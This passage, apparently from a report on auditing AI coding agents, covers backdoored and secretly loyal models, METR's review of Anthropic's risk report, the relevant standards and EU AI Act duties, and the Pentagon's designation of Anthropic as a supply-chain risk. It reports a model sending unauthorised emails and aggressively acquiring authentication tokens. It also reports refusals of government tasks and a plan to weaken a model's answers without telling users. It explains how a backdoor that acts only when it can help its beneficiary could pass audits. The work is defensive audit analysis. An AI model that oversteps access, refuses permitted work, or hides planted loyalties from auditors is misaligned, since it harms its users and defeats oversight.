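The argument for this claim takes up less than a page of a 186-page report, compared with about nine pages for the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to plant a capable backdoor without getting caught, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way because it wouldn't serve their interests.

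The second half of that argument applies only to catastrophes. Someone who wants to steal keys from thousands of coding agents has an ordinary motive, which is money, so the company using the coding agent can't infer from a low risk of catastrophe that its key is safe.

The first half is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic expected backdoors from intentional data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Both statements could be true if Anthropic is better at noticing someone interfering with its training than at finding the resulting backdoor. But noticing interference would help little against poisoned web text, because its author never accesses Anthropic's systems.

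These documents are more useful for understanding how a sound model can misbehave. The February report disclosed that Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal trials. An auditor who reads this should carefully check which credentials the coding agent can access.

### Secret loyalties

The developer's assurance is least reliable if someone senior at the developer is the attacker. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has covertly trained it to serve the interests of a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a few people at the top of an AI company could give its models secret loyalties and use those models to help seize power.

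Hughes and colleagues say they built ToxScreen, their collection of backdoored models, partly for outside auditors looking for secret loyalties. They point out that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, so the auditor might have only the weights. Their closest test to this case is a set of models that turn negative about one famous person. The person's presence in the conversation is the trigger, and the prompt contains no special word for a scanner to find.

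A real secret loyalty would be harder to detect than this. ToxScreen assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, but an auditor wouldn't know whom the model was loyal to. If the auditor tested 500 possible people and organisations with about 150 prompts each, the number used per candidate in Hughes and colleagues' trigger search, the test would take about 75,000 answers. That is affordable, but it would reveal only a model that openly favours someone in conversation. A model that acts only when it can help its beneficiary, for example by weakening a rival company's code, could pass.

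Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they describe two warning signs that an auditor can look for without knowing the trigger. Some of their backdoored models scored very differently from normal on tests of truthfulness, and some became easy to jailbreak in general. Neither sign proves that someone planted a backdoor, but either is a good reason to investigate further before deploying a model.

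### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of the section that contains the claim about engineered misalignment. Anthropic had concluded that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

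METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the assessment would have revealed a higher risk had there been one. The version METR read included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

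METR's reason for agreeing matters more to an agent auditor than the agreement itself. Even if a model needs great skill to cause a catastrophe, it needs little to leak a key. SilentCall's backdoor worked in a model with only 4 billion parameters. A judgement that rests on limited capability must also be repeated for each more capable model.

The review was also narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not inspect the weights or training data for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

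The risk report covers events up to 15 July 2026, before Claude Opus 5 came out, and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It is mainly about what a misaligned model could do inside Anthropic or another powerful organisation, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models less likely than harm from its own use. An auditor of the coding agent is interested in customers' use, which the report covers less.

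An auditor could therefore cite the review as evidence that a knowledgeable outsider had read the developer's case and found its monitoring weaker than the developer had claimed. The review is not evidence that the weights are uncompromised, that a newer model is equally safe, or that the model behaves well in the customer's harness.

METR had reached a similar verdict before, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether AI could automate research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A careful reader can catch that kind of mistake from documents alone, but not a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about.

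More access would help, but the developer decides how much to give. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. It has also said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mother Jones compares this unfavourably with the independence required of bank examiners.

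Even a reviewer with full access would need to know what to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. This is a fair criticism of the claim about engineered misalignment, because "the risk is low" is very hard to test. An outsider could much more easily check a statement such as "two people approved every change to the training data for this release, and we ran these three backdoor searches on the final weights".

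### Standards that describe the risk

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It covers backdoors from poisoned data and from direct changes to a model, and treats both as supply-chain attacks when the target is a generative model. An auditor can use it to complete a threat model and name attacks consistently. However, it is voluntary and doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing a model.

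CAISI's January 2026 request for information also covers poisoned models, but it only asks questions and imposes no duties.

The OWASP lists are closer to practical instructions. The 2025 list for language model applications advises developers to use models from verifiable sources and to check their signatures and file hashes. This makes developers responsible for those checks, which is sensible when the model is a downloaded file. The separate list for agents also counts compromised models as a supply-chain risk.

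The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to dividing up the work. Its brief on agent security assigns these responsibilities:

- Developers anticipate how customers will use their models, assess general risks, and improve defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory.
- Deployers restrict the agent's permissions, isolate it, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate.
- Users decide how much access to grant.

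The brief names prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as the three main routes of attack. It doesn't include a compromised model, and none of the duties it lists is to show that the weights are free of planted behaviour. The Forum warned about backdoors from poisoned data in its separate response to NIST, so it knows about the problem. It also recommends that guidance for each party cover the layers that party controls, which implies that the developer should be responsible for keeping the weights free of planted behaviour.

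### The EU AI Act

Unlike the standards, the EU AI Act creates legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

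This duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which may be a company that built an agent on another developer's model and can't inspect that model. To address this, Article 25 requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access the company needs to comply. It doesn't explicitly require the supplier to search for backdoors or share the results. Under Article 25, a company also takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

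High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. An ordinary coding agent normally wouldn't qualify, so Article 15 wouldn't protect the company in the running example.

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. If a model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk under the Act, Article 55 also requires its developer to test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. That last duty seems to cover attacks that alter the weights, but the article doesn't require a certificate that the weights are clean.

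The rules are weakest for small publishers. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies an existing model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SilentCall's backdoor took a few thousand training examples, which require far less compute than that. Someone who published such a fine-tune might break other laws, but would have no duty under these provisions to document or test it.

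The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company should confirm the current date before relying on Article 15.

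### The Pentagon treats the developer as the risk

Audits usually treat a model's developer as a supplier to trust or monitor. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The dispute was about permitted uses. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Negotiations failed, and the department made two designations under different laws. Anthropic challenged both in separate courts, calling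 them retaliation for its public statements about AI safety.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal court in California found that the first designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The other case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the appeals court in Washington, D.C. had already refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one.

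The government argued that Anthropic could influence how the model behaved in a critical system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably worried a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court pointed to tasks Claude had refused for government users. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

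Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government also did not have to show bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the court's test as whether a supplier's actions could deny, disrupt or limit a function that the government considers necessary.

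Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic argued similarly when it requested a rehearing on 13 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company complained that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The September ruling still stood at that point.

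The case is a poor example of a backdoor because the restrictions were public and the Pentagon had negotiated over them. The ruling did not rest on altered weights or hidden behaviour. The Pentagon feared that the model would refuse to act, whereas the owner of the coding agent fears that the model will do something harmful. Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users would be a better example of a provider secretly changing what a customer gets.

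The majority was right that whoever trains and updates a model has lasting influence over everything built on it, a fact that agent audits often overlook. A customer can reasonably include the provider in its threat model without believing the provider is malicious. The Pentagon responded by excluding the supplier, but most companies that did the same would only replace one unexamined model with another.

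The designation also creates work for auditors. National Law Review advises contractors to identify their direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, which is much easier with an AI bill of materials. A contractor that replaces Claude has to repeat its behaviour tests on the new model.

### Who has to do what

For the coding agent, the duties divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Does anyone have to? |
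|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Developer | Yes in the EU for models with systemic risk; elsewhere mostly the developer's own commitments |
| Control and record changes to training data and weights | Developer | Partly, under the same EU cybersecurity duty |
| Search the finished model for planted behaviour | Developer, or anyone with the weights | No explicit duty; Article 15 may require it for high-risk systems |
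| Give customers the results of that search | Developer | No |
| Check a downloaded model's source, hashes and signature | Deployer | No, but OWASP recommends it |
| Limit what the agent can do if the model is hostile | Deployer | Usually a matter of contracts and general security law |
| State which claims about the model nobody checked | Auditor | No rule specific to agent audits |
| Check for secret loyalties on behalf of the public | An independent body with access to the weights | No |

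The deployer can fill some of these gaps by contract. Before choosing a hosted model, it could ask which backdoor searches the developer ran on that version, who can change the training data, and how soon the developer would tell customers about suspected tampering. A large customer might get these answers written into an agreement, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms. Its auditor can at least record that the customer asked and what the developer declined to answer.
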